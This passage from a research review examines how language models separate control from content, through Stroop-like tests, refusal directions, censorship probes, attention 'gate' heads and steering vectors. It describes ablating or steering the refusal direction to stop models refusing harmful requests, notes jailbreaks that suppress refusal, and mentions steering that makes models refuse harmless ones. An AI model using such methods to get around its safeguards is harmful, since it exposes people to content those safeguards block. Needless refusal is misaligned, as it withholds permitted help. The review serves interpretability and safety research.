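where $c_j$ is the strength of the correct-answer feature on that option, $h_j$ is how harmful the option looks and *r* is the refusal feature. Suppose that *c* is 1 for the right option and 0.3 for the wrong one, while *h* is 1 for the right option and 0.2 for the wrong one. When *r* is 0, the right option wins by 4 to 1.2. When *r* is 1, the wrong option wins by 0.4 to 0. The value of *r* is the same for both options, and their own content determines which of them loses.

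Subtracting the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, as did subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer heads. The toy equation implies that making the wrong option look more harmful or the right option look harmless should also help. Adding the harm feature to the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, but making the right option look harmless did not work consistently. Anthropic's researchers suggest that the model may assess harm with several features across many layers, so that suppressing one is not enough.

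The refusal feature fits the definition of a control signal well. It does not specify an answer, it worked across nearly all of the 129 questions, and intervening on it alone was enough. The result resembles a closed output gate. The feature seems to play a similar role when users list medical symptoms and ask for a diagnosis, or request a fake invoice. Its triggers are more dispersed and depend heavily on content, because a model has to understand a request to recognize harm in it. The base model still scored 100% with the harmful statements, so post-training either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions.

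### Stroop tests on models

*Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models that take both images and text on the Stroop task and similar tasks. These included naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color and identifying an object with a false label on it. Average accuracy fell from 0.852 when the two sources of information agreed to 0.567 when they conflicted, and larger models generally lost less.

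Text models, or at least older ones, also show interference. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six models without step-by-step reasoning. In the flanker task, where only the central letter of a string matters, the models were almost perfect when the other letters called for the same response, but only 40 to 60% correct when they called for a different one. The models may also have had trouble finding the center. On the card-sorting test that patients with prefrontal damage fail, the models sorted 27 to 44% of cards correctly, compared with 70 to 80% for typical adults.

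Interference shows that two sources compete for the output, but not what settles the competition. A model with a strong enough color pathway could name the ink without any control signal. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence because they also asked the models to read the words in the same images. Of 43 models, 37 were about equally accurate at both tasks, so in the models that do both well, the instruction must change which source wins. None of these models has anything like the task units that Cohen and colleagues built into their network, and we cannot tell from accuracy alone what does the same job.

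*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) suggests that such a signal would not always be enough. Wang told models that "doctor" means "forest" in a particular document, then measured how strongly they preferred "forest" to "hospital" as a word related to "doctor". In the control version, the same definition applied to a neutral word such as "class". Compared with this control, the familiar meaning weakened the preference for "forest" or its equivalent in all 11 models. In three of the four kinds of redefinition, words with stronger familiar associations produced more interference, much as expected from the Stroop model.

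For the fourth kind, where a word such as "small" takes on the meaning of its opposite, Wang patched activations from the control version into the conflicting one. Patching the defined word, its new meaning and the word in the question restored 92 to 106% of the lost preference, depending on the model. But when the activation for the new meaning came from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases, even though the familiar answer still lost support. Weakening the familiar answer was therefore not enough, because the new answer also needed support specific to it. This doesn't rule out a general signal to follow the definition, because the patches copied whole activations and the other item usually had a different new meaning as well.

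In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) looked for features that respond to conflict itself. People do better on a conflicting Stroop trial when the previous trial also conflicted, which may mean the first conflict already engaged control. Hu showed models images of two colored words and asked for both ink colors. When the second word conflicted with its ink color, 12 of 13 models gave the correct color a higher probability if the first word also conflicted than if it matched. Hu acknowledges that a conflicting first word may also just make the instructions clearer.

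In one of these models, InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 that were more active when both words conflicted with their ink. Ablating the group raised the error rate on a conflicting second word from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word matched its ink, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when the first word also conflicted. Ablation made little difference when the second word matched its ink.

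Removing the color-naming signal from the Stroop network would have a similar effect, since the word pathway would then determine the answer, which would still be correct when word and ink agree. However, conflicting trials may simply be harder and so more vulnerable to any damage. The errors help distinguish these explanations. A model that had lost only its color-naming signal should output the written word, but the ablated model sometimes answered "ink", which suggests that the damage went beyond selection. The features are also active in many unrelated contexts and have no clear interpretation, so they look more like general machinery that the task needs than a dedicated control component. A simple check would be to ablate an equally large group of other frequently active features.

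## Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Post-training teaches assistants to turn down some requests that they have the knowledge to answer. Refusal is therefore a natural place to look for selection that is separate from content, and researchers have studied it more than any other case. A refusal signal differs from the color-naming signal in the Stroop model because turning it up always produces the same kind of response, a non-answer. It is closer to an output gate, which either blocks or lets through whatever the model has stored for that request.

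### One direction and several kinds of refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found a single direction in each model that affected refusal. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and interfering with it could stop them from refusing harmful ones.

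Disabling refusal had little effect on most of the models' other abilities. The largest Llama-3 model's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on the MMLU knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, in this model from 61.8% to 59.5%. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. The drop could mean that refusal helps models avoid falsehoods, or that the direction also carries other information.

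There is some evidence for the second explanation. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction to affect refusal while leaving responses to harmless requests unchanged. On average, TruthfulQA scores fell 40% less with this direction than with a difference in means. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, for example, the score fell from 61.1% to 56.7% with the trained direction and to 52.8% with the difference in means. So a good part of the damage came from other things the difference in means had captured.

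It is also unclear what the original direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger". When they added the direction and asked a Gemma model about the benefits of yoga, the model refused and explained that yoga can be dangerous. The direction may have led the model to represent yoga as harmful, or the model may have begun to refuse and then produced a plausible reason.

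Later work found that refusal has more than one dimension. In every model they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ whose combinations also affect refusal, provided that no coefficient is negative:

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

These combinations form a cone. Perpendicular directions can still influence each other through later layers, so the researchers also looked for directions that meet a stricter test, where removing one leaves the reading along the other unchanged throughout the network. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B the effects of these directions accumulated, so more than one mechanism seems to contribute to refusal.

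Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests too incomplete to answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them increased refusals in much the same way, across requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for missing information.

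The directions were less interchangeable when Joad and colleagues removed one. Without the direction for safety refusals, models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. The refusal signal thus seems to have a shared part and some parts specific to the reason for refusing. The latter specify the style of the response but not the answer that the model withholds.

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when models reason step by step before answering, the reasoning disrupts steering of refusal with a single direction.

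### Harmfulness and refusal

Comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it accepts can't show whether a direction represents harm or refusal, because the two always occur together in these examples. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the chat formatting.

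At the end of the request, activations clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model accepted was close to the harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, activations clustered by whether the model accepted or refused, so the same request was close to harmless ones that the model accepted. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

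Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone can't distinguish them. The researchers therefore told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A judgment of harm would produce "Certainly", while a refusal would produce "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

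This is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm intact, because models also use "No" to refuse. In slides by Zhao and colleagues, the model normally answers the same question about making a bomb with "Certainly", but answers "No" after they add the refusal direction. Presumably, adding the direction did not make the model represent bombs as harmless. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the work, a reader objected that a real refusal would mean declining to answer the question. The researchers conceded that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words associated with refusal.

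Other results show more directly that a model can still recognize harm when it fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal representation of harmfulness. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) also weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. On jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

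Harmfulness affects refusal, as it must if a model is to refuse selectively, and refusal has less effect on harmfulness. But the link can break, and *HARC* (2026) treats this as a weakness and trains models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions. Harmfulness is probably not a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues found that it varied more across risk categories than refusal did, and *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, another LessWrong post, found that its subcategories did not converge on one direction.

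### The same detection with different responses

Political censorship provides another way to compare what a model recognizes with how it responds. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied nine open models from five developers. In all of them, a probe perfectly distinguished 24 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government from 24 matched controls. This is weak evidence that the models recognize sensitive subjects, because with only 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions, a probe can separate almost any two groups. Probes also perfectly distinguished food from technology and reproduced randomly shuffled labels.

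A harder test was to train the probe on five sensitive topics and test it on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was between 93.8% and 100% in the eight models tested this way, while probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% on prompts they had not seen. These models therefore represent political sensitivity in a form that generalizes across topics.

Their responses had much less in common. Frank had people review 32 answers to sensitive questions in Chinese from each of four models. Reviewers found propaganda in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from a DeepSeek model. GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was accurate in 88% of its answers, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was evasive in 59%. A model's developer is only a rough guide to its policy. On a scale from 1 to 5 for pro-government framing in Chinese, Zhipu's GLM-Z1 averaged 3.75 and GLM-4 averaged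 1.08.

GLM-Z1 also clearly withholds knowledge it has. It gave accurate, detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused Chinese questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

A model can withhold an answer without refusing. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, while its two successors refused none and received the highest possible score for pro-government framing. Counting refusals alone would have made the newer models look less censored. A refusal direction may therefore describe only a small part of what determines a model's response.

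Frank also tested whether removing the direction for political sensitivity would leave the facts intact. In GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and the DeepSeek model, removing it did not make the models confuse one event with another. But their behavior hardly changed either. Of 32 responses, accurate ones rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. The models had refused few of these questions before the change, so this is a weak test of whether someone can change the policy and keep the knowledge.

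Qwen3-8B, by contrast, confabulated in 72% of its answers, for example by describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. Frank concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its policy on political topics. That may be right, but the intervention was severe. Multiplying the reading along the direction by 0 would have removed it, but the strengths used multiplied it by between −1 and −19, which could put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Applying the same intervention to a safety direction never made the model describe the wrong event. This is evidence against general damage, although the disturbance would also have been smaller if the reading along that direction was smaller on these questions.

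### A gate head and its amplifiers

If models recognize a sensitive request and then respond in different ways, some components must turn the recognition into a response. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for these components in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs of sensitive and harmless prompts. Frank first measured how much each attention head directly raised the logits of refusal words relative to the logit of a normal answer.

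The most interesting head in Qwen3-8B, in layer 17, ranked only 292nd of 1,152 heads by this measure and contributed less than 1% of the direct effect on the output. But when Frank tested ten candidate heads by patching, this one stood out. Replacing its activation on a sensitive prompt with its activation on the matching harmless prompt closed 1.13% of the gap between the two prompts, measured by how well the model predicted the harmless answer. The opposite swap moved the harmless prompt toward the sensitive one by 0.34% of the gap. Both effects are small, but well beyond what chance would produce.

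This head attends to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in harmless ones. Frank calls it a gate, and uses "amplifiers" for the later heads that strengthen its signal. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position, so they seem to pass on a decision more than they process the request's content. Removing the gate weakened the contributions of 5 of the 6 later heads tested in Qwen, 3 of 5 in Phi and 2 of 3 in Gemma. The first measure almost missed the gate in Qwen because it leaves out a head's indirect effects through later heads.

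The word "gate" overstates this head's role, because removing the corresponding head in Phi left the model refusing 30 of 30 requests, and 32 of 33 in a later test scored by people. Intervening on ten heads across several layers reduced refusals in the later test from 33 to 8. In Gemma, a broad intervention reduced refusals only from 30 to 29. No head in these experiments determines by itself whether the refusal signal reaches the output. The early head helps start a process that can continue without it. The MLP layers also contribute, accounting for about 23% of the direct effect in Qwen.

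### Before and after post-training

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asks when refusal develops during training and what information it depends on. Most of the work is on OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, has released copies of the model from many stages of training. For each of three datasets, Reblitz-Richardson computed the difference in means between moral and neutral texts. These three directions span what the paper calls the moral subspace.

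This subspace forms early in pretraining. After 1,000 steps, its cosine similarity with its final pretrained version was already 0.869, and it later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, reducing the similarity to 0.757, and later stages of post-training barely moved it. A probe could distinguish moral from neutral content perfectly at every stage.

By contrast, the base model has only a weak precursor of the refusal direction. Comparing harmful with harmless requests in the base model gives a direction whose cosine with the finished assistant's refusal direction is only 0.155, while random directions with the same covariance as the activations have a cosine below 0.070 in 95% of cases. Noisy estimates can't explain the low value, because each direction was almost the same when computed from different halves of the prompts. The precursor also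 grew no closer to the refusal direction during the last part of pretraining.

Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.155 with 0.999, but 0.999 comes from comparing two stages of pretraining. Comparing 0.155 with 0.757 is fairer because both values span the start of post-training. Some of the remaining difference could come from the chat formatting, because the refusal direction is measured just before the assistant's reply, a position with little meaning for a base model.

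Even so, the difference is large, and it agrees with what Du and colleagues found in other models, where post-training preserved the direction for true versus false statements but greatly changed the refusal direction. Together with GLM-Z1's answers in English, these results support the idea that post-training mostly adds a way of selecting behavior and leaves the model's knowledge in place. But post-training also rotated the moral subspace, so adding selection is not its only effect.

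### How much moral information affects refusal

A model that represents moral content might use all of it when deciding whether to refuse, or only a simple signal that a request is harmful. To find out, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests, such as help with embezzling an employer's funds and help with managing them honestly. The experiment patched activations from one request into its twin, but only along the *k* most important directions in a set of moral directions. It then measured how far this moved the readings along the refusal direction and along a separate direction for moral judgment. For each reading *r*, the result is a share of the effect of patching everything:

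$$R_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in } r \text{ from patching } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{change in } r \text{ from patching the whole activation}}$$

The refusal results below come from 42 pairs in OLMo, 23 from the original run and 19 from a replication.

| Moral directions patched | Judgment | Refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
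| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

The effect on judgment kept growing as more moral directions were patched, but the effect on refusal leveled off after three. Patching a single harmfulness direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, about as much as patching any number of moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a signal for harm and does not depend on most of what the model represents about morality. About 76% of the effect on refusal came from outside the 16 moral directions.

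The pattern appears in both sets of pairs, but the evidence for it is weak. Only one direct comparison has an interval. It restricted the patch to the moral subspace, and the effect on judgment exceeded the effect on refusal by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. That interval includes zero, and the paper estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle the question. The experiment also measured internal readings, not actual refusals. OLMo rarely refuses requests like these, and it refused even the most serious requests in a graded series only about 17% of the time.

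### OLMo and Llama

If refusal depends on little besides harm, disabling it should not affect moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with 48 scenarios in which the model had to choose the morally better answer. In OLMo, refusals of a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to zero, while accuracy on the scenarios fell from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one scenario. The next table compares three models on another set of requests, all harmful.

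| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Judgment before | Judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.604 |

Llama misjudged 7 of the 36 scenarios it had previously got right, even though it still refused almost half of the requests. The 95% interval for the drop in accuracy runs from 0.06 to 0.25. Random interventions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The off-target effect on judgment appeared before the intended effect on refusal. At half strength, accuracy had already fallen by 0.083 while the refusal rate was still 0.90.

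Patching at layer 12 suggests why. In Llama, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harmfulness direction alone accounted for only 0.59 of the effect on refusal. In OLMo, the moral directions accounted for 0.43 of the effect on refusal and 0.53 of the effect on judgment. Llama's refusals seem to draw on much more of its moral information than OLMo's do, so interfering with them would disturb that information too. But the gap between judgment and refusal in OLMo is small at this layer, so the choice of layer affects how large the contrast looks.

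After the intervention, a probe could still decode moral content from the activations with perfect accuracy in all three models. A probe would therefore not have detected the damage to Llama, which still had the content but used it less well.

The two-way test also requires changing the content and checking that control stays the same. Reblitz-Richardson came close to doing this in OLMo by removing the direction for moral judgment. Of 100 harmful requests, 12 switched from being answered to being refused, and none switched the other way. However, accuracy on moral questions didn't fall (it went from 0.742 to 0.758), so the intervention apparently failed to change the content it was meant to change. The new refusals therefore don't show that control depends on content, and this half of the test still needs to be done.

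Structural separation has even less support. In OLMo, the top attention head provides only 11.7% of the attention heads' contribution to the refusal signal, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. The MLP layers supply 38% of the whole signal. In gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that disabled refusal and left the text coherent. The model's decision could also change while it reasoned. Inserting an argument for refusing into its reasoning made it refuse 7 out of 7 harmless requests that it did not consistently refuse without it.

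How far refusal separates from content thus depends on the model and the kind of content. The Llama and Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues studied represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In the 13 older models that Arditi and colleagues tested, changing refusal left most factual knowledge and mathematical ability intact, which satisfies the control half of causal separation. For moral judgment, that half holds in OLMo and roughly in Qwen2.5 but fails in Llama-3.1. None of these models has a separate part for refusal that someone could edit without changing anything else.

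## What a steering vector changes

Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by steering them, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. In symbols,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha s$$

where *h* is the residual stream at a chosen layer, *s* is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The researcher usually adds the same $\alpha s$ at every position of every text. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model the other way.

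A control component produces its signal inside the network, whereas a researcher adds a steering vector from outside. The vector meets the requirement that a control signal be the same for every answer because the researcher adds the same numbers each time. Its constancy is therefore no evidence that the model produces such a signal itself. The effect of the vector on the rest of the network is more informative.

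None of the common methods for making a steering vector guarantees that the model produces anything like that vector in ordinary use. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarizes these methods. A researcher can subtract the activations on one prompt from those on another, average this difference over many pairs, or train a probe on each attention head and steer only the heads that best predict the target property. A researcher can also train the vector itself until it produces the desired responses.

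### Where a head looks and what it copies

Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha s$ at every position, and consider one attention head in a later layer. Leaving out the rescaling step and the encoding of word order, the score that position *i* gives to position *j* becomes

$$\frac{x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} + \alpha\, s W_{QK} x_j^{\top} + \alpha\, x_i W_{QK} s^{\top} + \alpha^2 s W_{QK} s^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

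The last two terms don't contain $x_j$, so they shift the scores of all positions equally, and softmax cancels them. Only the second term can change where the head attends, by raising the scores of positions whose content matches the steering vector.

For example, scores of 2 and 0 for two positions give attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If steering adds −1 to the first score and 3 to the second, the weights swap. If it adds 3 to both, the weights don't change.

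The effect on what the head copies is simpler. Because the attention weights add up to 1,

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,(x_j + \alpha s)\,W_{OV} = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} + \alpha\, s W_{OV}$$

The head adds the same extra vector regardless of which tokens it attends to or what the text is about. Steering can therefore work through the QK part, by rerouting information as the railroad operator in Miller and Cohen's analogy reroutes trains, or through the OV part, by adding a fixed vector.

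### Steering a model to refuse

Cheng and colleagues measured how much of the steering effect depends on each part. To test the QK part, at every step they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights, and used those weights in the steered run. The loss of 8.83% is an average across three models and across steering toward and away from refusal. The next table covers only steering toward refusal and gives the share of 100 harmless requests that the models still answered.

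| What the researchers blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Changes in attention weights | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All changes in copied values | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| The vector's direct effect on copied values | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP inputs | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The models still refused nearly everything when their attention weights were frozen, but freezing the copied values instead made Llama answer almost as if it had not been steered.

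Rerouting is therefore a poor description of how these vectors work. The fixed message, $sW_{OV}$, also has recognizable content. When Cheng and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding for one head in Gemma, the top words were synonyms of "forbidden", even for a steering vector that was unreadable by itself.

But adding a fixed input can also select a pathway if it reaches neurons with a nonlinear response, as in the Stroop model. Blocking the vector's direct effect on the MLPs greatly weakened steering, so the vector may still change which neurons respond to the rest of the text. Cheng and colleagues did not look inside the MLPs, so we don't yet know whether it does.

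Between 8% and 11% of the connections between components after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the steering vector's effect, and the remaining connections recovered almost nothing. In two of the models, vectors made in three different ways had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. Each vector also worked well through a circuit found for another, while a random circuit of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

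One explanation is that the model has its own machinery for refusing and all three vectors activate it. Another is that any vector added at that layer has to take much the same route to the output. Testing a vector for an unrelated behavior, such as answering in French, would help distinguish these explanations, but the study covers only refusal, at one layer per model.

Other vectors do redirect attention. *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) reports this for audio models. Its vector is built by contrasting an instruction to focus on the meaningful part of a recording with an instruction to focus on all of it. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds a vector only to an attention head's queries, so its direct effect has to come from the attention scores. What a steering vector changes seems to depend on the contrast used to build it and on where researchers add it.

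### Editing a state or pushing an answer

Steering can produce the right output without putting the model into the state that normally produces it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found a way to tell whether steering changes that state or only the output. They trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers edited the activations at the token for this bit to represent the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged.

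For example, suppose an edit changes the model's record of a light from on to off. The model should then answer "on" if the next move is "flip the switch" and "off" if it is "leave the switch alone". An edit that only pushed the model toward answering "off" would produce "off" in both cases.

The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the move changed the result accordingly. Shih and colleagues call such an editable state a register. It is active content, because later layers treat it as a fact about the current situation. (The model had been through training that required it to write out this state, so other models may not keep one in such a convenient place.)

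They then asked whether function vectors work the same way. A function vector is a steering vector for a task, such as translating English into Spanish. To make one, researchers give a model ten examples like "dog → perro" followed by a new word. They also shuffle the pairs in other prompts so that the words are wrongly matched, and find the attention heads whose outputs most improve the answer when inserted into these shuffled prompts. The function vector is the average output of those heads on correct prompts. It looks much like a control signal, since the same vector has to yield "perro" for "dog" and "gato" for "cat".

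If a function vector recreates the model's own state, copying the activation from a correct prompt into a shuffled prompt should work, and the vector should still work when scaled down to the size of the natural difference between the two activations. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on 64 new prompts per model, using present-to-past conversion in Qwen and translation in Llama. Each score is a share of the gain from copying the correct activations at the chosen layer and all later ones.

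| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same length also worked, with scores of 0.612 to 0.665, which means much of the effect didn't depend on the right function vector. In Llama, only the right function vector worked.

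Another test kept the task but changed which labels stood for its answers. The unsteered models adopted the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match, and part of it stayed tied to the old label. At least part of the steering effect therefore favors a particular output, which is evidence against a general signal for the task.

These results come from one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The model's own correct activation also had no effect at this layer, which suggests that the model represents the task at other positions or collects it later. There is better evidence that Minder and colleagues' direction for choosing between prompt and memory is part of the model's ordinary computation, because the instructions themselves shift the activations along it.

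### One vector with several meanings

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths $\alpha$. This is a counterexample to the common assumption that a steering vector can be named after the behavior it causes, with $\alpha$ setting only how strong that behavior is. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steer toward one task each but steer toward an unrelated third task when added together.

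A few neurons are enough to show how strength can change the meaning of a direction. Let *g*(*z*) be *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, and combine three neurons that read the same direction:

$$f(\alpha) = g(\alpha-1) - 2g(\alpha-2) + g(\alpha-3)$$

This output is 0 up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, and is 0 again from 3 onward. Three more neurons with higher thresholds could trigger a different behavior at a strength of 5. The Stroop toy had a mild version of the same problem, because its signal stopped working when it was too strong.

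Hewitt's experiments show that a vector can reliably cause a behavior at one strength without being "the direction for" that behavior. They don't show that ordinary steering vectors change meaning in this way, because Hewitt searched for vectors with these strange properties. A difference in means might behave better. Hewitt replies that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are also odd objects, that trained vectors usually steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define what makes a vector natural. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

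### A weight edit that amounts to steering

Like adding a steering vector, editing a model's weights may change its behavior without changing the content it has stored. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at math without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

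The small model's main trouble was repetition. It ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems, often writing the same few lines over and over. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one of each pair productive and the other looping, and took the difference in means. Call this direction *q*, scaled to length 1. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains what came next. Astra picked 64 neurons in each of two layers and changed their value vectors:

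$$v_u' = v_u - 6\,(q \cdot v_u)\,q$$

A factor of 1 instead of 6 would have removed each neuron's push toward looping. A factor of 6 reverses the push and makes it five times as strong. The output of the layer then changes by

$$-6\,\Big(\sum_u a_u\,(q \cdot v_u)\Big)\,q$$

where the sum runs over the edited neurons and $a_u$ is each neuron's activation. Whatever the text, the change lies along *q*, and the activations determine only its size. This is the steering equation with a strength that varies from token to token, and Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*.

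The edit let the model use an ability it already had. With its long-form reasoning switched off, the unedited model scores 44 to 52% on the same problems, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). In Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the math score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. A single direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of problems, so this is an unusually clear case of changing a model's weights and behavior without changing the content it stores.

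It is much less clear that *q* identifies the part of the model responsible for looping, since several different interventions can evidently stop it. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reduced looping by training a small number of weights. The changes were concentrated in the first three layers, far from the two that Astra edited. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked as well as an edit confined to the most affected channels. Combining Syed's edit at half strength with Astra's raised the score to 62.2%, compared with 52.1% for Astra's alone in the same setup.

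Successful steering shows that a model's later layers can turn an added vector into a change in behavior. If the same vector leads to different correct answers on different questions, it doesn't need to contain those answers. Showing that the model has a separate control component requires evidence about how it works without steering. Some part of the model should write along the vector's direction in ordinary use, the amount it writes should predict the behavior, and changing that amount within its normal range should alter the behavior as expected.

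### Reliability and off-target effects

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma models bring given concepts into their answers. It also measured side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematical ability and safety. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects. Stronger steering generally increased both the expression of the concepts and the side effects. In other languages, the vectors often still brought the target concept into the answers, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

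Steering works best with broad targets. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail on a Gemma model. From the broadest level to the most specific, the combined score fell from 2.76 to 0.07 with a difference-in-means vector and from 2.94 to 1.72 with a trained vector. Prompting scored around 3.0 at every level. One possible reason is that a general tendency can apply to any text, whereas a specific target requires particular content at particular places, and a constant vector is poorly suited to providing that.

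Prompts don't act like a constant push. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations on the same response with and without an instruction to be sycophantic. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They therefore trained a gate that sets the strength at each token:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\, g(h_i \cdot w + b)\, s$$

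Here *g* again sets negative values to 0, and training determines *w*, *b* and *s*. This method outperformed ordinary steering and compared favorably with prompting on some benchmarks. In Yang and colleagues' broader comparison, one version of it made the larger Gemma model express concepts very strongly, but this still came with side effects.

Fine-tuning can also be more accurate than steering, though not always by much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could judge an argument's logic regardless of how believable it was. On a measure that penalizes bias toward believable arguments, Gemma 2 9B scored 98.25 in English with steering, 98.78 with fine-tuning and 69.92 when prompted to reason step by step. Steering may also generalize less well. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* subtracts the weight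 changes of one small fine-tune from those of another with the opposite aim, and reports that the resulting direction often generalizes further than a steering vector.

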